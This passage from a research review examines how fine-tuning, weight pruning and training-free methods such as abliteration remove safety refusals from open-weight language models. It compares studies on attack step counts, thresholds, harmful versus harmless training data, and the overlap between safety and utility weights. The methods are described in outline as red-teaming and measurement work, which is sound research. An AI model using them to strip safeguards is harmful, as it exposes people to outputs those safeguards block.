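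Some runs end before attack success reaches the threshold. The number of steps they need is unknown but above the step limit, and experimenters should report it that way. Suppose three runs with different random seeds cross the threshold after 40 steps, after 120 steps, and not at all within 1,000. The median is 120 steps, however long the third run would have taken. Counting the third run as 1,000 steps gives a mean of 387, which would be larger with a higher limit. Dropping it lowers the mean to 80 by excluding the most resistant run. If most runs never cross, the median can't be calculated, and the share that crossed within the limit is more informative.

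### How two models can swap places

Suppose an experimenter trains two invented models, A and B, on the same harmful examples at two learning rates. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model and learning rate | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, low | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| B, low | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| A, high | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
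| B, high | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

At the low learning rate and a threshold of 0.2, A breaks after 20 steps and B after 50, so B looks more robust. Raising the threshold to 0.8 reverses the order, and A breaks after 200 steps and B after 100. Using the high learning rate with a threshold of 0.2 also reverses it, and A breaks after 20 steps and B after 10.

Both thresholds are valid. A starts losing its safety behavior early but loses it slowly, while B keeps its safety behavior for longer and then loses it abruptly, and no single number can describe both patterns. The attacker chooses the learning rate, however, and would use the high rate on B, so the 50 steps B lasted at the low rate offer little reassurance.

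The judge score at which an answer counts as a successful attack is a second threshold, which readers may not notice. *LoX* rates answers from 1 to 5 with a judge and counts only a 5 as a success, while another study discussed below uses a similar scale and counts 3 or more.

### From hundreds of examples to one

The first results, from 2023 and 2024, drew attention because so little fine-tuning was needed to remove safety behavior. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) summarizes several of them. The shadow alignment method removed safeguards with 100 malicious examples while preserving the models' other abilities. Lermen and Rogers-Smith used LoRA on Llama 2-Chat models of up to 70 billion parameters and reduced their refusal rate on unsafe instructions from 100% to about 1%. Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's safeguards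 with 340 examples. A team led by Xiangyu Qi found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat gave more harmful answers even after training on harmless data from Alpaca or Dolly, two collections of ordinary instructions and answers.

Later attacks needed less fine-tuning. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) reports that 94.9% of harmful requests succeeded within ten tries after five training steps, compared with 10.9% when the models only saw the examples in their prompt. Examples from one category of harm, such as fraud, usually made attacks succeed in other categories too. However, a 26% chance of success per try would be enough to reach about 95% in ten independent tries.

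*Fool's Gold* (2026) cites an attack called GRP-Obliteration that needs only one unlabeled prompt. The attack uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates many answers to a prompt and trains the model on their scores, so training on one prompt can still take a lot of compute.

### Worst-case harm with a limit on lost ability

These studies used different models, data and judges, so their numbers can't be used to rank models. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied one protocol to 21 open models, most with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The set includes base models, aligned models and five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defenses.

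Of the nine attacks used, two train on harmful requests and answers, one by changing all the weights and the other with LoRA. Another trains on a French translation of the harmful data. Three "jailbreak-tuning" attacks add a fixed framing to every harmful example, such as a claim that the answer is for educational use. Two attacks train on harmless text from books, again one with all the weights and one with LoRA. The last attack does not change the weights and optimizes numerical inputs that no typed text would produce.

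For each model and each fine-tuning attack, an automatic search tried 40 settings. It varied the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$ and the number of steps from 16 to 1,024, along with the prompt format and other details. The team scored the results with StrongREJECT, in which a judge decides whether an answer refuses ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$) and rates how convincing ($c$) and how specific ($s$) it is from 1 to 5:

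$$\text{score} = (1 - r)\,\frac{c + s - 2}{8}.$$

A non-refusal rated 5 and 4 scores 7/8, while a non-refusal with no useful content scores 0. The average over all requests therefore depends on both the number and the quality of the harmful answers.

The search could easily have produced models that no longer refused requests but had also lost much of their ability. To exclude these, the team kept only settings that lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by at most 10% of its original value. A model that started at 45% could fall to 40.5%, which means answering about 25 more of the 560 questions incorrectly. Among the remaining settings, they reported the most harmful.

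For every model, at least one attack raised the harm score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters all reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Greater size didn't protect Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which reached 0.93 in a smaller test after LoRA training on 64 harmful examples.

Base models serve as a control because they show how a network without prior safety training behaves after the same attack. Averaged over the malicious attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its base model both refused 10% of requests afterward, so safety training had no visible remaining effect on the refusal rate. A small effect remained in Qwen3-4B, which refused 15% of requests, compared with 9% for its base model.

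Loosening the limit on lost ability can only raise the reported harm, because it adds settings to choose from. With a 20% limit, harm rose further, most noticeably in Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. With no limit, the most harmful setting for one attack on Qwen3-8B cut the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. A model this badly damaged might agree to every request but be of little use to an attacker.

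The team optimized the search only for harm and applied the limit afterward, so some of the 40 trials probably tested settings that ruined the model. Optimizing for both harm and ability might find worse cases within the same limit.

A less capable model can also appear more resistant. Under malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base 0.84, but their refusal rates were close, at 12% and 10%. The smaller model scored lower because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing.

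TamperBench shows that safety training in these models doesn't survive a determined attacker, but it is less informative about how much effort the attacker needs. A model that breaks after 16 steps can get the same score as one that breaks after 1,024. When nearly every model ends up with a score close to the maximum, the effort needed to reach that score may be the only remaining difference between them.

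### Harmful and harmless training data

Fine-tuning on harmful answers trains a model to do the opposite of what safety training taught it, so it measures how quickly the model can learn to comply. Harmless fine-tuning contains no harmful requests, so any loss of refusal is a side effect, and the size of that loss shows how well refusal survives unrelated changes. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

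Hossain and colleagues tested a defense called CRL, which groups a model's representations of harmful requests together. After harmless fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harm score of 0.35, while a version trained with CRL scored 0.26. Under malicious attacks, both scored 0.85. CRL might help a developer worried about customers accidentally damaging the model, but it offers almost no protection against someone who wants to remove refusal.

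Fine-tuning on even a little harmless data can severely weaken safety behavior. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained aligned models on 100 harmless examples, and attack success rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. The damage was similar whether the examples were chosen at random or because their gradients conflicted most or least with safety. This suggests that the damage doesn't come from a few unusual examples that push the weights against safety training.

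*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) selects unusual harmless examples for fine-tuning. Harm peaked at about 50 to 100 selected examples and then fell as the set grew, possibly because the extra examples were less relevant to safety. The number of examples is therefore a poor measure of the attack's strength in that setting.

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on harmless questions with human-written answers, then repeated the experiment with the same questions and training procedure but with answers the model had written itself. Training on its own answers damaged the model's safety behavior far less. The damage apparently comes from learning new content or a new style. The number of harmless examples needed to remove safety behavior therefore partly reflects how far those examples differ from what the model would have written.

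Like Zhu and colleagues, Guo and colleagues argue that a model fine-tuned on harmless data still recognizes harm, but that the link between recognition and refusal is disrupted. They passed intermediate activations to the output stage, much as Weng and colleagues did. After fine-tuning, refusal words still became more probable through the later layers, but compliance words rose in probability earlier and ended up more probable. Training on a few safety examples restored refusal, and starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase could cut attack success by 50% without any training. *DataShield* (2026) also found that harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable after harmless fine-tuning, while the tendency to comply increased.

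This is good evidence about harmless training, but it doesn't show that harmful training works differently, because Lee and colleagues' probes also continued to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones after an attack with 100 harmful examples. Both kinds of training may leave the model able to recognize harmful prompts and differ mainly in how directly they teach it to comply.

### Chance and small changes of setup

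Fraser and colleagues tested how much safety scores vary by chance. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca, using five random seeds for each combination. They gave the models the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, with some randomness in token selection. After four passes through Dolly, Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Scores also varied when they tested the same fine-tuned model repeatedly.

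A spread of 9 points in attack success could easily change the amount of fine-tuning that appears necessary to remove safety behavior. In the invented example, A's attack success at the low learning rate rises from 0.45 to 0.60 between steps 50 and 100. At that pace, a difference of 0.09 corresponds to 30 steps.

Real differences between runs can be much larger. In the *LoX* experiments, three runs of the same 10-example attack on a version of Mistral-7B had success rates of 68%, 0% and 42%. With a threshold of 50%, only the first run would count as breaking the model. A single run could therefore have made the model look either very fragile or completely robust.

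Studies disagree even about whether harm rises or falls over a long fine-tuning run. Fraser and colleagues found that harm rose or stayed level with more passes through the data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who tested four models on five harmless datasets, found that harm generally rose in the first one or two passes and then declined. When the trend can reverse, as it did for Gemma in the Geometric Fragility Score experiments, the point at which a model first crosses a threshold doesn't show whether the final model is unsafe.

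Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose that safety researchers choose fine-tuning settings as developers do and measure harm in the resulting model. Developers who fine-tune a model for a task normally pick the settings and stopping point that give the best accuracy on held-out questions. In the experiments, accuracy was generally highest after the last pass, when harm had often fallen again. In both 8-billion-parameter models, harm was close to its original level by then. A study that stopped after one pass would have reported more harm than a typical developer would see.

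This rule suits accidental damage. An attacker doesn't care about accuracy on school mathematics and will stop training at the checkpoint most useful for harm. TamperBench's search is meant to capture this case. The two rules can select different checkpoints from the same run, so their results can differ and both be correct.

### Does more safety training raise the cost?

*LoX* tested whether the amount of safety training affects how much safety behavior survives fine-tuning. It aligned Llama-2-7B on four amounts of preference data, which brought attack success to 0% or 1%, and then fine-tuned each version on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The paper's summary gives attack success after fine-tuning as 33% for the version with the least alignment data and 15% for the one with the most. Its detailed results show a larger gap, with 53% for the least data, and a separate comparison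 of the same two versions gives 47% and 11%. Attack success was lower with the most data in all of these results, but it didn't fall perfectly smoothly as the amount of data increased.

| Alignment examples | Attack success after fine-tuning | Share of top structure kept |
|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | 53% | 0.39 |
| 32,800 | 32% | 0.45 |
| 45,000 | 36% | 0.46 |
| 65,600 | 15% | 0.56 |

The last column concerns the weight change that alignment made, $\Delta W_{\text{align}}$. If $P_k$ keeps only the part along its top $k$ directions (10 in the table), the measure compares how much of the total change they account for before and after fine-tuning:

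$$R_{\text{align}} = \frac{\lVert P_k\,\Delta W_{\text{align}}\rVert}{\lVert \Delta W_{\text{align}}\rVert}, \qquad R_{\text{ft}} = \frac{\lVert P_k(\Delta W_{\text{align}} + \Delta W_{\text{ft}})\rVert}{\lVert \Delta W_{\text{align}} + \Delta W_{\text{ft}}\rVert}.$$

The table gives $R_{\text{ft}}/R_{\text{align}}$. Versions that kept more of this structure generally lost less safety, and *LoX* interprets a lower ratio as a loss of safety knowledge.

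But the ratio can fall even if fine-tuning removes none of the alignment change. Suppose that change has size 4 along the top directions and 3 elsewhere, so its total size is 5 and $R_{\text{align}}$ is 0.8. If fine-tuning leaves the top part at 4 and raises the rest to 7.5, the total becomes 8.5, $R_{\text{ft}}$ falls to 0.47, and the ratio is 0.59. A low ratio may therefore mean that fine-tuning added large changes elsewhere. The table can't separate these explanations because it covers only four versions, which also differed in how long they trained.

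The paper's main experiment is more informative because it deliberately changes the top directions. It takes the part of the alignment change along the top six directions, adds another 1.25 times that part to the weights, and fine-tunes the result. The table shows attack success for the version with the most alignment data.

| Fine-tuning data | Aligned model | With strengthened directions |
|---|---|---|
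| School mathematics | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| 10 examples of total obedience | 84.3% | 42.3% |

The improvement on the first four datasets is large, so these directions seem to matter. But the 42.3% is an average of three runs that varied widely, at 12%, 38% and 77%. For the version with the least alignment data, strengthening the directions raised the obedience attack's success rate from 69.3% to 81.3%. More aggressive training also reduced the benefit. With a higher learning rate on Dolly, the most helpful checkpoints had attack success rates of 60% without the change and 33% with it. At the highest learning rate on school mathematics, the advantage disappeared.

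The form of the safety answers may matter as much as their number. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, suggest that models forget stock refusals easily because the same short sentence follows every harmful request. They trained three base models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. Some versions learned to answer the harmful instructions with fixed refusals, and others learned to explain what is harmful about the particular request. They then trained each version on 10,000 harmless instructions. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received an answer rated 3 or higher, before and after this second round of training.

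| Model | Fixed refusals | Request-specific answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Every model ended up safer with request-specific answers than with fixed refusals, but not every model lost less safety. Llama retained more safety with specific answers, as its harmful rate rose by 26 points, compared with 38 with fixed refusals. The difference was small for Mistral, whose rate rose by 60 points with specific answers and 63 with fixed refusals. Qwen's rate rose by 30 points with specific answers and 26 with fixed refusals, so it ended safer only because it started safer. The specific answers were also much longer, and Zhang and colleagues say that they haven't separated the effects of length, variety and connection to the request.

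A model's safety before release is not a reliable measure of how well that safety will survive fine-tuning. In the same study, a Mistral model gave harmful answers to 0.06% of requests and a Vicuna model to 7.6% after preference training on a standard dataset. After both were fine-tuned on the same harmless data, the rates rose to 75.4% for Mistral and 48.5% for Vicuna.

### Why a step count is an upper bound

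Suppose $C$ is the cost of the cheapest attack that would remove a model's safety behavior. Every successful attack that researchers have tried costs at least $C$, so

$$C \le N_\tau(a)$$

for each such attack $a$. If a model breaks after 200 steps, the cheapest attack takes 200 steps or fewer. A better learning rate or dataset could lower the figure, and no later experiment can raise it. The history of these attacks, from hundreds of examples to one, consists of such reductions.

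We learn even less about $C$ from a failed attack. If safety behavior survives 1,000 steps of one fine-tuning recipe, that recipe needs more than 1,000 steps to remove it, but another might need 10. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often claimed their defenses resisted thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best defense lasted only several hundred in independent tests. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compares the longest fine-tuning runs in earlier papers and warns that some were far longer than a successful attack needed. It also notes that the runs used different models, data, text lengths and batch sizes, so even rough comparison is difficult.

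Training for longer is the simplest way to strengthen a failed attack. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defenses to four models and attacked each combination at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each attack trained the model on 9,000 harmful examples three times over, and the team measured harm and ability at 21 points. In every run, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. At the highest learning rate, the defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B ended within 0.013 of the undefended one.

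One exception was a defense called VAA, which kept Zephyr-7B's harm score low at every checkpoint. In several other runs, harm rose only as the model lost general ability, so the harm score overstates what the attacker gained. But the team deliberately varied only the learning rate and the length of training. An earlier study had overturned the original results for two other defenses, RepNoise and TAR, by changing details such as the random seed, the training software or the data. VAA might likewise fail on Zephyr under a different fine-tuning recipe.

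Zloczower and colleagues borrow a check from research on image classifiers, which is to double the attacker's budget and see whether success increases. If it does, the first budget was too small to support a claim of robustness. Hossain and colleagues' tests of a defense called Booster show how much the attacker's budget can affect the results. Against an attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, a tuned version of Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full LoRA attack, every version of Booster they tested left every model's score at 0.82 or higher.

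Some attacks require no training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that abliteration and prefilling broke models that developers had hardened against fine-tuning. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligned but Fragile* that random noise in the weights, or storing them at lower precision, can weaken safety even without an attacker. A model may therefore withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning and still stop refusing after an attack that involves no training.

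## Do the weights that matter for safety overlap with those that matter for ordinary tasks?

An attacker who can edit a model's weights can also end refusal without training, by setting some weights to zero. If the model can still do ordinary tasks afterward, its refusals depended on weights that those tasks don't need, and if it loses both abilities together, the two share weights. Researchers therefore score how important each weight is for refusing and for ordinary tasks, and call the top-scoring sets the safety region and the utility region. How much the regions overlap depends on the scoring method, how many weights count as top-scoring, and which behavior the researchers call safety.

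### Scoring weights, neurons and directions

Two common scores come from pruning, the practice of deleting weights to make a network smaller. SNIP estimates how much the loss on an example would change if one weight became zero. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model finds the example's answer probable. For the weight $W_{ij}$,

$$I_{\text{SNIP}}(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|.$$

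The derivative is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight moves, and the weight must move a distance of $|W_{ij}|$ to reach zero. A weight of 0.5 with a derivative of 0.2 scores 0.1. The examples are harmful requests with refusals for the safety region and ordinary instructions with helpful answers for the utility region.

Wanda needs no derivatives. It multiplies the size of the weight by the size of the inputs that reach it:

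$$I_{\text{Wanda}}(W_{ij}) = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2,$$

where $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$ over all the answer tokens in the dataset. A weight of 0.5 with inputs of size 10 scores 5, while a weight of 2 with inputs of size 1 scores only 2. Wanda estimates the effect on the layer's immediate output, whereas SNIP estimates the effect on the final answer.

Other methods score neurons, each of which corresponds to a whole row or column of a weight matrix. SafeNeuron removes a neuron, measures how much the internal representation of a harmful request changes, and keeps the neurons that score highly on every request in the dataset. Another method, by Chen and colleagues, looks for neurons that safety training changed. *SafeSeek* (2026) gives its score as

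$$S(n) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{harmful}}\,\big|a_n^{\text{aligned}}(x) - a_n^{\text{base}}(x)\big|,$$

where $a_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$. Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, train a probe to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts and keep the neurons with unusually large positive probe weights. As with any probe, this doesn't show that the network uses these neurons to refuse.

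A region can also consist of directions. ActSVD multiplies a layer's weight matrix $W$ by its inputs on a dataset and finds the directions in which the outputs are largest. If these directions are the columns of $U$, then $\Pi = UU^{\top}$ projects onto them, and $\Pi W$ is the part of the layer that produces those outputs. In ActSVD, the contribution of each direction is called a rank.

### Subtracting the utility region

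A weight can score highly on refusals without being specific to them, because a model also needs grammar and reading comprehension to write a refusal. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, introduced the usual way of dealing with this. They take the top $q$% of weights for safety and leave out any that are also in the top $p$% for utility:

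$$S(p,q) = S^{\text{safety}}(q) \setminus S^{\text{utility}}(p).$$

For ranks, they use an orthogonal projection. The part of the layer that they remove is

$$\Delta W = (I - \Pi^{\text{utility}})\,\Pi^{\text{safety}}\,W.$$

Suppose a layer's output is (1, 2), the safety direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the utility direction is (1, 0). The output's component along the safety direction is 2.2, which gives the vector (1.32, 1.76). Removing the part of this vector that lies along the utility direction leaves (0, 1.76), and subtracting that from the output gives (1, 0.24). The utility component is still 1, while the safety component has fallen from 2.2 to 0.79. It stays above zero because the method doesn't subtract the part of the safety vector that lies along the utility direction.

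Either subtraction guarantees that the remaining safety region is separate from the measured utility region, so the separation alone is not evidence that safety and ordinary tasks depend on different weights. Deleting the remaining region would provide that evidence if it made the model refuse less often without reducing its ability on ordinary tasks.

### What happens when the safety region is deleted

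Wei and colleagues ran this experiment on two Llama-2 chat models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, deleting under 3% of the weights raised attack success to nearly 100%, both on plain requests and under two kinds of attack. Average accuracy on six language tasks stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 before. When the team instead removed the top 6 safety ranks out of 4,096 while protecting the top 96 utility ranks, accuracy stayed at 0.58, and attack success reached 71% on plain requests and 97% with an adversarial suffix.

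Without the subtraction, deleting the top-scoring safety weights cut accuracy to about 0.35, and deleting only the top safety rank cut it to 0.38. Random guessing would score about 0.375, since three of the six tasks offer two possible answers and three usually offer four. The model had therefore lost nearly all the ability these tasks measure. It also stopped refusing, but the test counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the text was incoherent.

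The loss of ability in the 3% result also looks larger when compared with the guessing rate, because a fall from 0.58 to 0.50 would remove about 8 of the 20 points by which the model beat guessing. The rank result is therefore better evidence that part of refusal is separable. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (Karamat and Chamon, 2026) reran the experiment on the same 7-billion-parameter model. Deleting 2.95% of the weights again gave high attack success (91%) with some loss of ability (52.2% to 47.1% on a different benchmark).

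The overlap varies within a network. When Wei and colleagues compared the top 5% of weights for safety and for utility, they overlapped less in MLP blocks than in attention blocks. Attention heads also differ from one another. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) reports that safety training confined to some heads badly damages ability, while training the same number of parameters in other heads gives equal safety with much less damage.

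### Weights that support harmful answers

An experimenter can also look for weights that help a model write harmful answers. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, using three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They modified SNIP to keep the sign of $W_{ij}\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial W_{ij}$, computed on harmful answers. If the value is negative, deleting the weight would make the harmful answer less probable. They then excluded the weights important for ordinary instructions.

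The remaining region contained 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model. Deleting these weights sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the team also disabled refusal and wrote the start of a compliant answer. Under an attack with an optimized suffix, the harm score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.281 to 0.002. The deletion left most abilities intact, with the largest loss in following instructions.

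The controls make this the strongest case for separable weights. Deleting random weights with the same sizes and locations had almost no effect, and deleting the next-highest-scoring weights reduced harm less. When the team scored weights on trivia questions instead, deleting the highest-scoring ones reduced trivia accuracy and harmful answers roughly in proportion, so the method doesn't make every ability look separable.

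Safety training may create the separation. Orgad and colleagues could remove harmful answers from aligned models with less loss of ability than from the corresponding base models. They also tested training checkpoints of one model, OLMo-3-7B. Up to supervised fine-tuning, the apparent separation came mostly from refusal and disappeared when they disabled refusal, but from direct preference optimization onward it remained even with refusal disabled. They acknowledge that more training of any kind might have had a similar effect, which they can't rule out without a controlled experiment.

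The deleted weights are necessary for most harmful answers but don't contain the whole ability to write them. A model with only these weights doesn't work. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the lost ability. The deletion was also less effective against a prompt containing 256 examples of compliance, where Llama's harm score fell only from 0.425 to 0.239.

### Why the size of a region is a poor measure of depth

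Wei and colleagues suggest that the sparsity of the safety region could measure how brittle a model's safety is, since a small region would leave an attacker little to remove. But the measured size depends on the search method. Orgad and colleagues removed refusal from the same model using Wei's method and their own, which looked for weights that suppress harmful answers. The effects on behavior were similar, but Wei's method deleted about 2,600 times as many weights. Like the number of fine-tuning steps, the size of a region whose deletion ends refusal is only an upper bound on what an attacker needs.

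The two sets of deleted weights had an overlap of just 0.02%, but how to interpret this figure depends on the sizes of the sets and the formula used. The larger set is about 2,600 times the size of the smaller one, so even if it contained all of the smaller set, their intersection over union (IoU) would be only 1/2,600, or about 0.04%. If the 0.02% is an IoU, as the paper's other overlap figures are, then about half of the smaller set lies inside the larger one. If it is instead the share of the smaller set that also appears in the larger, the sets are almost disjoint.

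### Do different datasets pick out the same weights?

If a region is responsible for a model's safety, researchers should find the same region whichever harmful requests they use. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this by computing a safety region from each of ten datasets per method. One dataset came from the method's original paper, and the other nine were samples from a public collection of harmful requests. They then divided the number of components shared by all ten regions by the number found in at least one, and repeated this after subtracting a utility region. The table gives the range across models and thresholds.

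| Method | What it selects | IoU of ten safety regions | IoU after subtracting utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights in LoRA matrices | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Li and colleagues describe most of these overlaps as low to moderate and conclude that current methods don't find a stable region. To judge the numbers, one needs to know what chance would produce. Two random sets that each contain a fraction $q$ of the weights share $q^2$ of them and together cover $2q - q^2$, so the expected IoU is about

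$$\frac{q^2}{2q - q^2} = \frac{q}{2 - q}.$$

Two random sets that each contain 1% of the weights have an expected intersection over union (IoU) of about 0.005. For ten such sets, it is about $10^{-19}$. The regions of that size that SNIP identified in Llama-2-7B had an IoU of 0.29, far above chance.

A ten-way IoU is also much stricter than a two-way IoU. Suppose each region has 100 weights, of which 80 appear in all ten regions and 20 appear in no other region. Any two regions then have an IoU of 80/120, or 0.67. All ten together have an IoU of 80/280, or 0.29, because every region adds its own 20 weights to the denominator. The measured 0.29 is therefore compatible with up to 80% of each region's weights being common to all ten. The actual share is probably lower, since weights outside this common core are likely to appear in several regions.

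Random sets are a weak baseline, however. Wanda's score includes the size of the weight, which is the same for every dataset, so its regions would overlap considerably even if the datasets had nothing to do with safety. The IoU of ten regions computed from ordinary text would be a stronger baseline.

Subtracting the utility weights is more informative. With SNIP on Llama-2-7B, removing the top 2% of utility weights from safety regions that each contained 1% of the weights lowered the IoU from 0.29 to 0.18. In the example, removing half of the common weights and half of the others would leave the IoU at 40/140, or 0.29. Removing half of the common weights and none of the others would lower it to 40/240, or 0.17. The measured fall therefore suggests that the weights found with every dataset are more likely than the others to be needed for ordinary tasks too.

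Much of the remaining instability seems to come from changing the source of the data. With SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, the IoU after subtraction fell by only 3.3% when the last of the nine similar samples was added, but by 23.7% when the original dataset was added last. Li and colleagues also computed regions from single categories of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. For SNIP and Wanda, categories closer in meaning tended to give more similar regions, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77, though these are based on only ten pairs of categories. For SafeNeuron, the correlations were 0.12 to 0.28. The weight-level scores apparently reflect the subject of the requests as well as refusal.

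NLSR's IoU of 0.01 on Mistral-7B may instead result from how LoRA represents updates. A LoRA update is the product of two matrices, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. Two training runs could therefore learn the same update with matrices whose large entries are in different places. The IoU of those entries would be low even though the models behaved identically.

The team could reproduce only the first stage of a fourth method, SafeLayer, which looks for a block of consecutive safety layers. In that stage, the models began to process harmful and harmless requests differently in similar middle layers with all ten datasets. The second stage looks for the block's exact boundaries by scaling the weights of candidate layers and counting refusals of harmless requests. The original scoring code wasn't available, and neither a phrase search nor a GPT-4 judge reproduced the published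 results. Different prompts also gave different boundaries. In Llama-2, for example, refusals peaked when the scaled block ended at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29.

Chen and colleagues report that their neuron-level method is more stable. According to *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), intervening on about 5% of neurons restored 90% of safety behavior, and random trials repeatedly found similar sets of neurons. This doesn't contradict Li's results, because it is easier to find similar sets when only the random seed changes than when the dataset changes. The safety neurons also overlapped significantly with neurons for helpfulness but had different activation patterns, which suggests that the same neuron can serve both purposes in different ways.

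### Do safety updates have directions of their own?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked at how training changes weights instead of which weights a finished model needs. They subtracted the base weights from the aligned weights in five Llama and Qwen models and took the top $k$ directions of the difference, $U_k$. Some defenses assume that these directions carry safety. The team then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics, on harmful answers, or on a mixture, and split each resulting update $\Delta$ into two parts:

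$$U_kU_k^{\top}\Delta \quad\text{and}\quad (I - U_kU_k^{\top})\,\Delta.$$

For both harmful and mathematics updates, the share along the top directions was about the same as the share along random ones. If the top directions were specific to safety, harmful updates should have lain along them more than mathematics updates did, but they didn't.

The top directions had a larger effect on behavior, but the effect was not selective. One experiment used Qwen-2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. The table compares the whole fine-tuning update with the parts of it that lie along half of the available directions. Harm is a judge's average score on a scale from 1 to 5.

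| Part of the update applied | Mathematics accuracy | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 1.55 |
| Along the top half of directions | 0.55 | 1.80 |
| Along random directions | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| All | 0.60 | 2.16 |

The top directions accounted for more of both the gain in mathematics and the harm. When Ponkshe and colleagues removed the top directions instead, mathematics accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harm fell at a similar rate. They found the same pattern in models they had trained only for safety, which weakens the objection that ordinary alignment mixes safety with general instruction-following.

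They also searched for a safety subspace elsewhere by comparing the main directions of different updates. If the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are $k_1$ and $k_2$ perpendicular directions of length 1, their overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^{\top}Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)}.$$

This measure is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. Random subspaces with $k_1$ and $k_2$ dimensions in a $d$-dimensional space have an expected overlap of $\max(k_1,k_2)/d$, which is 0.024 for 100 directions each in 4,096 dimensions. All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but harmful updates overlapped more with mathematics updates than with the alignment update they were undoing. In the models trained only for safety, the largest overlap was between the safety and mathematics updates.

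The activation test used 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. Activations from the two harmful sets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the mathematics prompts, and the team concludes that there is no distinct safety subspace in activations either.

The overlap measure ignores where activations lie within a subspace, so that conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose every harmful prompt gave the activation (1, 0) and every harmless one gave (−1, 0). Both sets would span the same line, so their overlap would be 1, yet a probe could separate them perfectly. Real probes separate harmful from harmless prompts well, and deleting one direction can stop the network from refusing. A high overlap therefore shows that two kinds of prompt use the same dimensions, but the network may still treat them differently. The same is true of weight updates,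 since an update and its exact reverse have identical subspaces but opposite effects.

### How far do the results conflict?

The four main studies use "safety" for different things and test them differently.

| Study | What it locates | How it tests the result |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Weights and ranks that support refusals | Deletes them and measures refusal and ability |
| Orgad and colleagues | Weights that support harmful answers | Deletes them and measures harm and ability |
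| Li and colleagues | Weights, neurons and layers linked to refusal or safety training | Repeats the search with other datasets |
| Ponkshe and colleagues | Main directions of change in safety training | Keeps or removes them in later updates |

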